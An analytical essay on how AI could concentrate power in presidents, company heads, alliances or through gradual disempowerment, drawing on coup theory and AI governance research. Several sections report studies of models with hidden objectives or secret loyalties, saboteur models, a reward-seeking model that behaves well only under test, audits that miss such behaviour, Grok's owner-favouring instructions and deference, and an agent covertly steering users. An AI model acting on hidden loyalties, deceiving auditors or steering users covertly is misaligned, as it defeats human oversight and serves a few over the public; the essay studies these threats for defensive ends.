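Democratic governments also buy surveillance technology, and Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* finds that it is eroding rights in both democracies and autocracies. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, has made the most developed argument about what AI could do for an elected leader in the United States.

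In an October lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) starts from the premise that practical limits have constrained presidents more than the constitution has, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. He argues that AI removes those limits by monitoring staff and applying the president's wishes to every decision. He adds that it also expands what a president can do in emergencies, law enforcement, public messaging and secret military operations. He concludes that, because existing law allows most of this, a president could gain near-total command of the executive branch without a coup.

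Career officials can slow a president's orders partly because civil-service law protects them. An agency generally needs a reason to dismiss them, and it can't lawfully punish them for refusing to break the law. But a president can weaken this protection. In January 2025 Trump revived a plan to remove it from career staff in policy jobs, and his administration estimated that the change would affect about 50,000 people. Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI could also expose officials who quietly delay, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies create new legal protections for them.

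The claim that AI can extend a president's control has some early support. In 2025 DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a choice between new conditions and resignation. Rozenshtein argues that the same technology could check every email and memo for dissent. An agency could also train a model on the president's speeches and orders, then use it to decide questions the president has never considered, such as the rules for a wetlands permit. Such a model would give presidents, who have traditionally had time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, an "opinion" on everything.

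So far AI has changed the executive branch less than this suggests. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reported that the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, but only about half were in operation or on trial. In May, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) acknowledged that the best AI systems had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

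A model of the president's preferences might also give power to someone other than the president. Rozenshtein suggests keeping the model accurate by having the president check a few of its decisions. The people who train the model and choose which decisions the president sees would then control the rest, so a few aides could hold power that appears to be the president's.

Courts would have some power over these decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they can strike down an agency's decision if it lacks a reasoned basis, and a model's prediction that the president would want a particular wetlands decision is not evidence about the wetlands. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason was a pretext. AI could weaken this check by writing a plausible justification for every decision,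 leaving judges to work out which were sincere.

Civil-service law is a weaker check on abuses of government power once AI does officials' work. It protects an official who refuses an illegal order, but the refusal doesn't stop the order from being carried out if the agency can give it to software instead. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. An AI system built to keep government secrets wouldn't disclose such abuses by default.

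Rozenshtein's third premise, that AI expands what presidents can do, covers four areas, and existing checks are stronger in some than in others. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and the United States has more than 40 declared emergencies still in force. His example is Trump's use of emergency powers to impose tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law Trump had relied on doesn't authorise tariffs. Courts can therefore still limit how presidents use emergency powers, but in this case businesses had already been paying the tariffs for about a year.

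AI could also detect almost every violation of a law, including minor ones that officials used to ignore. Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would pursue only serious cases, so full enforcement would be much more severe than Congress intended. Criminal cases would still need judges and juries, whose number Congress and the courts control. This check is weaker in immigration cases, because immigration judges work for the Justice Department. They had more than three million cases pending in 2025, and an administration that wanted faster decisions could try to automate the judges' work.

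Rozenshtein is right that the First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government says to the public. Congress, however, bars agencies from spending money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". Its auditors have found agencies breaking this rule but can't punish anyone.

His argument is strongest on secret military operations. A cyberattack that AI carries out in minutes is over before a judge or a congressional committee hears about it. Secrecy laws then hide the system's actions, which even its operators may be unable to explain.

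Congress could change the laws that permit this, but the president can veto restrictions on presidential power. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president needs only 34 of 100 senators to block an override. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of two-thirds. Congress has more leverage over the budget, because agencies can't run AI without money and the president needs Congress to approve it.

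Defenders of strong presidential control might reply that voters elect the president and don't elect the officials who slow things down. That is a fair reply where the orders are legal and the next election is free, because voters can remove a president who controls the bureaucracy too tightly. It fails if the president can use that control to harass opponents or interfere with the vote.

### Limits on what a government may do with AI

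If the government is the dangerous actor, safeguards have to restrict how the government itself uses AI, even when the AI works perfectly. Amodei proposed four such limits in June 2026. All four work only if someone outside the government's leadership can enforce them, which would be hard in a one-party state.

First, he wants fully autonomous weapons to answer to courts, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. In the United States, this would replace some of the protection soldiers provide by refusing illegal orders. A switch held by judges is of little use in a fast operation they don't know about, so the training matters too.

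In China the same rule would not protect the public from the party, because the party stands above the courts and decides what counts as legitimate authority. Weapons that obeyed the party would therefore satisfy the rule. The rule could still protect the party from its leader if several senior officials had to approve the weapons' use, although Svolik's account of collective leadership suggests that this protection would last only while those officials could remove him.

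Amodei would also ban the use of such weapons at home, by the police as well as the army. He accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign invader but sees no justification for using them against Americans. US law already restricts the army's role in domestic policing, but the Insurrection Act lets a president override it, and a new ban with a similar exception would not stop a president who invoked it. A one-party state could also pass a ban, but the ruling party would decide whether to obey it. In China, that is the same party that sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989. Foreign inspectors could do little to help, because a drone built for the border can also fly over a city.

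He also proposes stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk. The police often need a warrant to demand someone's location records from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers without one. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, describes how agencies could combine purchased data with social media posts to identify anonymous protesters. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close much of this gap in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

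This limit would barely affect a one-party state, which can demand data instead of buying it. Chinese law requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work. China's 2023 draft rules on facial recognition left the security forces free to identify people without permission, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China’s AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. A state can therefore restrict companies' use of personal data while keeping its own access to it.

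Amodei's last proposal would give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This would help people who can't afford a good lawyer, but it wouldn't give them equal access to evidence, some of which the government may classify. In a Chinese political trial, even excellent advice would be nearly useless, because the party controls the court. Such advice might help more in an ordinary dispute with a local land office. Chinese citizens can sue local agencies and sometimes win, and the central leadership has reason to allow this because it learns from the lawsuits which local officials are misbehaving.

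None of the four limits would therefore bind a ruling party that controls the courts and the army, although two might restrain people beneath or within its leadership. Such a party could even adopt all four on paper. The result would be "symbolic safeguards", a term that Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* reports for accountability processes without real enforcement.

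Pressure would have to come from outside, perhaps from Amodei's coalition of democracies. Selectorate theory suggests that a ruling party would find the coalition's terms hard to accept. Chips and trade from the deal would enrich the whole country, but the party's leaders would have to give up tools that help keep them in power. They could refuse the deal even if most Chinese citizens would gain.

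## Individuals and small groups as the actor

A ruling party can turn down terms that would benefit its country, but only while officials, police and soldiers keep carrying out its orders. A single leader depends on such people even more, since one person can do very little alone. The case for treating an individual, or a few allies, as the dangerous actor is that AI could end this dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make that case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

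1. Leaders hold power only because many other people cooperate, and those people can refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. Developers could build that AI to obey one person.
4. So whoever commands the AI could run an organisation, or a country, without anyone else's consent.

In selectorate theory, a leader always needs a coalition of supporters. If AI replaces those supporters, the coalition could eventually consist of the leader alone. This could happen even if the leader didn't set out to seize power. A chief executive might automate the staff to save money and only later notice that nobody is left to object. Forethought expects many people who might seize power to be opportunists of this kind, who would act only if they had an easy chance.

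### Fewer people to refuse

Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 20 people, any one of whom can stop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The probability that the order is carried out is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that always complies replaces ten of them, the probability rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With only three people left, it is about 73%. Automating even part of the chain of command can therefore make an illegal order much more likely to succeed.

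Software that can refuse orders on moral grounds might help less than it seems. Suppose 17 copies of one model replace 17 of those people, and the model is exactly as likely as a person to refuse. The copies will usually all reach the same judgement, so together they add one chance of refusal, not 17. The probability that the order gets through is then 0.9⁴, or 66%. The same uniformity would be a great protection if the model almost always refused.

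The right unit of analysis may therefore get smaller as automation proceeds. By the blocking test, an AI company's staff count as part of the actor only until AI does their work. The actor then shrinks to a few executives, and perhaps later to whichever of them the AI obeys. This would take longer in an army than in a software company, because an army also needs machines that can replace soldiers in the field.

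AI companies already delegate some of their own research to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what they have disclosed about this. By Anthropic's account, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. Software also does most of the checking. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, or roughly one for every one to two million records the platform produces.

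People still set overall direction and approve the biggest decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues fear that companies will soon hand these tasks to AI too, and that a misaligned AI (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could then shape its own successors. But the risk of human tyranny may be greater just before that handover. AI would be doing the work and most of the review while a chief executive or a small committee still made the decisions, and few colleagues would be in a position to refuse.

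### Why a minority can win a coup

The calculation above treats each refusal as independent, which is unrealistic because people deciding whether to resist a coup pay close attention to what others seem likely to do. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this observation, using 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of coup attempts fail.

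Singh sees coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. Few officers want to shoot their colleagues, and fewer want to be on the losing side. Singh rejects the views that coups resemble battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

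This can defeat even a government that most officers prefer. Suppose an officer values staying loyal at 10 if the government survives, joining the plotters at 6 if they win, and backing the loser at 0. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *q*, joining is worth 6*q* and loyalty is worth 10(1 − *q*). He joins once *q* is above 10/16, or 62.5%, although he would rather the coup failed. If all the officers are like him, the coup will have whichever outcome they expect.

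Plotters therefore try to make soldiers expect others to support the coup. In Singh's standard example, they capture a radio station and announce that the army is already behind them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson describes another method from Singh's book. The plotters gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone present supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander leaves believing that the others agreed.

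Expectations can also save a government. In February 1981, Spanish Civil Guards held the parliament in Madrid at gunpoint while a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. Soon after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. The general withdrew his tanks within hours, and the men in parliament surrendered around midday.

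With AI, plotters would no longer have to convince the people with the weapons. Automated forces that obeyed one commander would act regardless of what other units were doing, and a king's broadcast would not send them back to barracks. Human officers would also be more inclined to join if they saw that some units were certain to take part. Davidson doesn't think the plotters would need most of the army. If 10% of the AI systems were loyal to them and the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough. Building military AI to stay neutral would therefore not necessarily prevent a coup.

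### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors that could let a small group use AI to seize power. The first is singular loyalty, where an AI system openly obeys one leader instead of the law or an institution. The second is secret loyalty, where the system hides whom it serves. Cotra fears that company insiders might plant this kind of loyalty. The third is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the AI capabilities most useful for taking power, such as strategy, weapons research or hacking.

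How easily someone can exploit each factor depends on the position they hold:

| | Singular loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Can claim the right to command government and military AI | Possible, but usually unnecessary | Would first have to take control of AI development |
| General | Possible if automated units answer to too few people | Would need help from those who build or buy the software | Possible if only a few officers have clearance |
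| Company head | Easy inside the company, hard outside it | Best placed, because the company trains the models | Has it by default before a model's release |

A head of state has a respectable argument for loyal AI, because presidents command the armed forces and soldiers have never had equipment that checks whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks a robot army obeying the American president alone would violate the spirit of the constitution, which divides control of the military, but he isn't confident that it would be illegal. Forethought also imagines a less blatant route. During a crisis with a rival power, the army buys AI trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The system then obeys some illegal orders, although no one decided that it should.

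In what Davidson calls an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his own power until none are left. His historical example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. This took years and the help of many people. With loyal AI, a president could replace the officials who obstructed him and clear protesters from the streets without needing soldiers who were willing to do it.

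A general has less formal authority and more rivals. Davidson doubts that a single commander could easily use automated units for his own ends, since the staff who procure and install the software would be better placed to do so. A group of officers might do better if only they had clearance to use the strongest cyber capabilities. The dangerous actor could then be a few people in the middle of the hierarchy, whom an analyst would miss by treating "the military" as a single actor.

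The head of an AI company has the best access to AI but no right to command an army. He would have to plant a loyalty to himself in a model and keep it secret for a long time. Davidson points out that a new testing method might expose the loyalty years after the model's release, if anyone had kept a copy. A president acts openly and does not face this risk. Armies will also probably use hundreds of AI systems for different equipment, with contractors checking the designs and security staff looking for foreign sabotage, so a loyalty planted in one general-purpose model might never reach the weapons.

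Forethought nevertheless considers company leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties, because the three factors reinforce one another. An executive whose AI researchers openly obey him could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and those models could do the same to their successors. If his company's AI were also far ahead of everyone else's, outside inspectors might lack the skill to detect the secret loyalty. Secretly loyal models could then widen his lead by doing worse work for other people.

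Other writers on secret loyalties sometimes leave out the chief executive. *AI Integrity* (2026) profiles four kinds of actor who might tamper with a model: foreign states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI. It describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise, and deterred by the prospect of prosecution. That description fits a disgruntled engineer better than a chief executive, who can direct other people's work and may influence what the company investigates.

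Researchers also disagree about how much open loyalty matters. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with loyalties that developers disclose, and asks technical researchers to concentrate on hidden ones. This is plausible for companies, whose customers can leave, but much less reassuring for a president, because citizens can't choose a different army. Davidson expects the public to object loudly to a robot army that obeys one person, but still thinks a determined leader might get one.

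### OpenAI's five days

The response to Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is the best-documented recent case of people refusing to cooperate with those in charge of an AI company. The board fired him on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to rehire him, and the board replaced her too, according to Fortune (2023). On Monday, staff began circulating a letter in which they told the directors to resign.

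The letter worked much like Singh's radio station. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 people had signed at first and nearly everyone had by the afternoon. Each signature made signing safer and refusing more awkward. The signatories also had jobs to go to, since the letter, quoted by Personnel Today, said Microsoft had promised positions to all OpenAI employees at a new subsidiary run by Altman. Noam Brown, a researcher, warned that without Altman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). When Altman returned, two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

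This strongly supports the first premise, but it is in tension with the idea that staff protect the world from powerful individuals, because OpenAI's staff used their leverage to restore an individual and remove the people whose job was to restrain him. They may also have had ordinary motives, such as protecting the value of their shares, which depended on the company's survival.

AI workers could have strengthened either Altman or the board, which might have used them to keep the company running even if the staff left. The outcome would have depended on whether the AI took instructions from the board or from the executives who managed it day to day. A company's charter can settle who has the right to give those instructions, but someone also has to make sure that the AI follows instructions from whoever holds that right.

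### The founders' argument about control

In 2017, OpenAI's founders quarrelled over one-person control while planning a for-profit company to raise money for computing power. Elon Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in a September email that became public through Musk's later lawsuit. They wrote that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that he feared an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and argued that it made no sense to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. In the same email, they asked Sam Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

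Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others either committed to staying or left. He quit the board in early 2018. Altman gave a similar account of the founders' purpose when he testified in 2026, saying that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk’s claims against OpenAI*).

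The emails show that people building advanced AI already took the individual seriously as a unit of analysis when their systems could do very little. They also give a small example of a check on individual power that AI might remove. Musk had the money but needed Sutskever and Brockman to do the research, so their refusal mattered. A founder with an AI workforce would have had less reason to accept it.

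They don't show that Musk, Altman or Hassabis planned to take over anything. Everyone involved was bargaining over his own position, and founders commonly want control of their companies. The 2026 trial didn't settle who had behaved well, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The founders also didn't agree on a lasting alternative. OpenAI's nonprofit status was supposed to keep AGI out of private hands. But according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, Brockman wrote in his journal in November 2017 that the company couldn't credibly claim to be committed to being a nonprofit if it planned to become a benefit corporation months later.

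### Grok and its owner

The closest any real model has come so far to having a personal loyalty is Grok, the chatbot from Musk's later company, xAI. In February 2025, users found that Grok had a standing instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed another unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing the instructions.

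In July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI acknowledged this was unintended and said it had emerged from the model's knowledge of its origins. Grok 4 had apparently inferred that it belonged to Musk's company and used his views to guide its answers.

If xAI's explanations are right, the first two incidents show that one employee could change a widely used AI system's answers to the public, and that the company's review process twice failed to stop such a change in three months. They don't show that Musk ordered either change. The damage was limited because the changes affected answers that thousands of people were reading. Outsiders wouldn't see the answers of a model used inside an army or a company's research department.

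The July incident is odder because Grok 4's deference to Musk may have emerged by accident. A secret loyalty is by definition deliberately instilled, so accidental deference would not qualify. It would still have given Musk the same influence over the model's answers, but an investigator looking only for tampering would have found nothing wrong.

### Searching for hidden loyalties

Whether a company head could get away with making an AI model secretly loyal to them depends on how well auditors can detect that loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in training. The model learned to conceal this goal, and the researchers asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the goal. The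 fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not find it.

A government inspector would often be in the fourth team's position. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found the same divide for planted loyalties, which outside audits rarely detected but checks of the training data detected reliably. An auditor the company lets in would therefore have a better chance of finding one, at least if the company hands over the real data.

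Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested detection on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

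The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% using the best tool, which had a second AI generate many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse than that tool, partly because the agent struggled to pick out the useful evidence. Success also varied with how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

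These rates could be too pessimistic, since the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and had no training data to inspect. But its task was also easier than a real inspection in some ways, because it knew that each model was hiding something and could guess ten times, while a real inspector would have to decide whether there was anything to find.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They gave a researcher two hours to judge which of five models were saboteurs, having trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. He classified all five correctly, with help from an automated auditor that had produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. The auditor's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among thousands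 of mildly suspicious conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself.

This was the easy version of the task, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Even so, the audit depended on a person reading transcripts, work that AI companies increasingly leave to AI. If an executive controlled the automated auditors as well as the model, removing the human reader would remove the step that caught two of the three.

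Models that behave well only when tested are harder still to detect. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) let a large Claude model learn to cheat on its training tasks. The model attacked outside companies' systems to obtain answers in simulations of recent hacking incidents, but in ordinary alignment tests it was very hard to tell from a well-behaved model. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can still reliably tell alignment tests from real use when asked to, even in more realistic test environments. A model with a secret loyalty could use that ability to behave well in tests and act on its loyalty only in real use.

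Auditors have an advantage with loyalties that they lack with other hidden goals, because a loyalty has a beneficiary. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes taking a list of likely beneficiaries and checking whether a model treats each one differently from comparable people or organisations. This method can find only beneficiaries on the list, so the choice of unit affects what auditors can detect. *AuditBench*'s loyal models favoured a country, for example, and a test designed around countries might miss a model loyal to its developer's chief executive.

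### Could anyone trust an AI army?

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Davidson that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, which might be a reason not to try. A company head who gave a model a hidden loyalty would have proved that models can have hidden loyalties, and would then have to wonder whether the model was also secretly loyal to itself. Filan thought even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a rogue AI should deter people who run AI companies, because they already live well.

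How much the risk of a rogue AI deters people from trying to seize power depends on what they have to lose. If someone values ruling at 100 and a rogue AI at 0, a 5% risk of a rogue AI makes the attempt worth 95, ignoring every other way the plan could fail. The risk then deters only someone who values their present life above 95. A contented billionaire might, but a president who expected to go to prison after the next election would not, and of the two, only the president would have a lawful claim to command the army.

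Davidson also replies that a company confident enough to sell its model to the army has already accepted some risk that the model is misaligned, and that adding a loyalty may not increase that risk much. He expects deliberate loyalties to become feasible earlier than spontaneous scheming, because a research effort could prepare a loyal AI to deceive its testers, while an AI acting on its own would have to deceive them without practice. He concedes that a plotter would want to deploy the AI across the army faster than competitors deploy theirs, and that fear of misalignment might slow this.

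The objection also does little to show that the rest of us would be safe. A leader who wrongly trusted his AI might still overthrow the government and then lose power to the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* thinks human plotters would make an AI takeover much easier, since they would have to give the AI power and couldn't easily use people to monitor it. Even without an AI takeover, a ruler who relied on AI advice for everything might be the actor in name only. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

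### Rivals and legitimacy

Other people will have AI too, and they could use it to expose or resist a plot. Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had equally capable systems. This is a strong objection to the claim that a company head could seize power, at least while several developers stay within months of one another and the army buys from more than one of them. If one supplier's models had a hidden loyalty, the army could still use the others' models to resist.

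Giving opponents equally capable AI is a less effective safeguard against a head of state. The opposition's AI might be as capable as the president's, and could draft lawsuits or predict his next move, but it couldn't command the army's drones, sign a permit or dismiss a prosecutor, because those powers belong to offices. Once the president has put loyal AI into those offices, the opposition can't restore the balance just by having equally capable AI outside them.

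The remaining objection is that power depends on people accepting it as legitimate. Plotters can capture a capital and still fail to govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. Soldiers have families and neighbours, and a country doesn't function if its teachers, dockers and tax officials stop cooperating. Davidson thinks even a president with a robot army would probably use as little force as possible, because it would help him if people still regarded his rule as lawful.

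AI weakens this constraint to the extent that it can do the dockers' and tax officials' work, which is the second premise again. Until AI can do that work, legitimacy protects a country far better against some individuals than others. Millions of people would see at once that a technology executive had no right to give orders to the army, but an elected president starts with that right and can lose it so gradually that citizens disagree for years about whether he has lost it. An executive who controlled the best AI but had no claim to office might therefore do better to offer the AI to someone with such a claim.

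## Alliances between actors, and concentration that nobody plans

A head of government has lawful command of soldiers, police and officials, and the head of an AI company has the models, the chips and the researchers. Each would find it hard to acquire alone what the other already has.

If the president and an AI company work together, the president doesn't have to seize the company. Nor does the company need to plant a secret loyalty in its AI, because the president, who commands the army, is asking for AI that obeys him. He can also classify the project and choose who inspects it.

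Governments and AI companies normally restrain each other. A government can investigate a company, sue it or take it over, and a company can refuse the government's demands, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in 2026. The company's staff can also quit or talk to reporters. In an alliance, the people who know most about what the AI does and the people with the power to investigate it both have reasons to keep quiet. Courts, legislatures and rival companies could still object, but they would have trouble finding out what the allies were doing.

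Rose Hadshar, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, describes a head of state who deploys military AI that is loyal to him personally. This requires weakening institutions, and companies that fail to coordinate against such a use of their systems. She notes that it doesn't require runaway AI progress or one company far ahead of the rest, because several equally good companies could be selling to the government. The head of state needs only one of them to agree. If there are five companies and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so he will find a partner about two times in three.

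Keeping the alliance together would be harder. Svolik observes that no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and the same is true here. After a takeover, the president could have the executive arrested, or the executive could turn out to have trained the AI to obey him instead. If both men foresee this, they may never attempt the takeover. Hadshar suggests that AI systems might be able to enforce deals forever, though she isn't sure the technology will allow it. If it did, allies would have less reason to distrust each other, and the public could no longer count on them to fall out.

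By the blocking test, the alliance is the right unit of analysis only until one partner can carry on alone.

### Apex AI, stage by stage

In the Apex AI scenario from 80,000 Hours, control moves from one partner to the other without anyone breaking an agreement or disobeying an order.

| Stage | Who appears to hold power | Who can still stop whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2029: Apex automates AI research, with rivals months behind | A firm | The government can take over Apex's work, and does |
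| 2029: Project Fortress puts American AI under a classified council | The US government | The other six council members can outvote Apex's three |
| 2032: the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers | An alliance of officials and executives | The president tries to block an Apex merger and fails |
| 2035: the American economy has tripled | The nation | A few executives could seize the council, and nobody else can check its advice |

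The council ended Apex's independence, so someone worried about companies would probably have welcomed it in 2029. But Apex had more influence than its three seats gave it, because the other six members relied on Apex's systems to understand what they were voting on.

The turning point comes in 2032, when AI companies already generate most federal tax revenue. Apex wants to merge with another developer, Paradox AI, and the combined company would control 60% of the computing power that trains and runs American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's architecture, predict that blocking it would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. Citizens consult their own AI advisers, most of which are weaker Apex or Paradox models, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The president drops the proposal.

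Anyone watching for a coup would have seen nothing wrong, because the president kept all his legal powers, but he lacked an independent source of advice. Paradox might have provided one, since detecting the bias in Apex's systems required models about as advanced as Apex's own. The merger removed the domestic company best placed to detect that bias.

The scenario assumes that for years nobody on the council has a capable outsider check the advice. It also assumes that people trust what an AI tells them about the company that made it. Hadshar's interviewer doubted this, since most people wouldn't expect ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that journalists and courts may matter more than the general public, and that events could soon move too fast for them to follow without AI.

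Apex's executives bargained for their seats, so some of this was deliberate. But 80,000 Hours says that AI advisers could come to favour their maker just because nobody thought carefully about how training might skew them. In that case, the president would have received much the same bad advice without anyone planning it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their societies even if no person or AI system tried to take it. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

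1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI that does the work better or more cheaply removes that need.
3. Companies and countries that keep using people anyway lose out to those that don't.
4. Institutions therefore drift away from what people want, until people can no longer steer them back.

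The need for people in the first step is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. States have depended on people too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

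An example from Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, illustrates the third step. In 2030, a company can buy AI that does a junior employee's job better and costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee. If the company has 100 junior employees who cost $50,000 each, keeping them costs $4 million a year more than replacing them. A kind employer might accept that for a while, but a competitor that replaces its staff can charge less. Countries face similar pressure. If some give up the benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say.

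*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a mechanism other than competition, in which an institution could remove people from its decisions because their deliberation looks slow and expensive next to an algorithm. The more it delegates, the less its staff remember how to do the job, and eventually they can't tell whether the algorithm is wrong.

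People could still be rich in such a world. But if their spending doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall from 70% to 1.4%, and companies would have little reason to care what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

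Kulveit and colleagues think that if a government taxed AI companies and distributed the money to citizens, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, but the government would no longer depend on their taxes.

An obvious objection to these scenarios is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that the scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also respond to what they expect, so the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers withdraw their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

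Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička's objection is strongest early on, while people still have work to withhold. Hadshar thinks that manual labour might become more valuable for a time, if robots lag behind software, and that people could use this leverage to strengthen their institutions. But she worries that voters would demand better handouts instead of better checks on power.

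The owners of AI could lose power, despite the objection that ownership will keep them in charge. English landowners were also in a strong position before the industrial revolution, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge. Owners may also struggle to supervise AI that makes decisions faster than they can read them. Even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, the drift would continue, because each owner would ask for whatever kept them competitive.

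### The intelligence curse

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even the people at the top may lose control. Under the intelligence curse, states and companies stay in charge, at least at first, but lose their reason to look after anyone else. Drago and Laine say powerful actors care about ordinary people because people offer a return on investment, usually through taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether those actors stay in power.

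Suppose schooling a child costs a government $10,000 and raises the taxes that child will later pay by $15,000. If automation cuts the extra taxes to $1,500, the government loses $8,500 on each pupil. It might still pay for schools because voters insist or ministers care about children.

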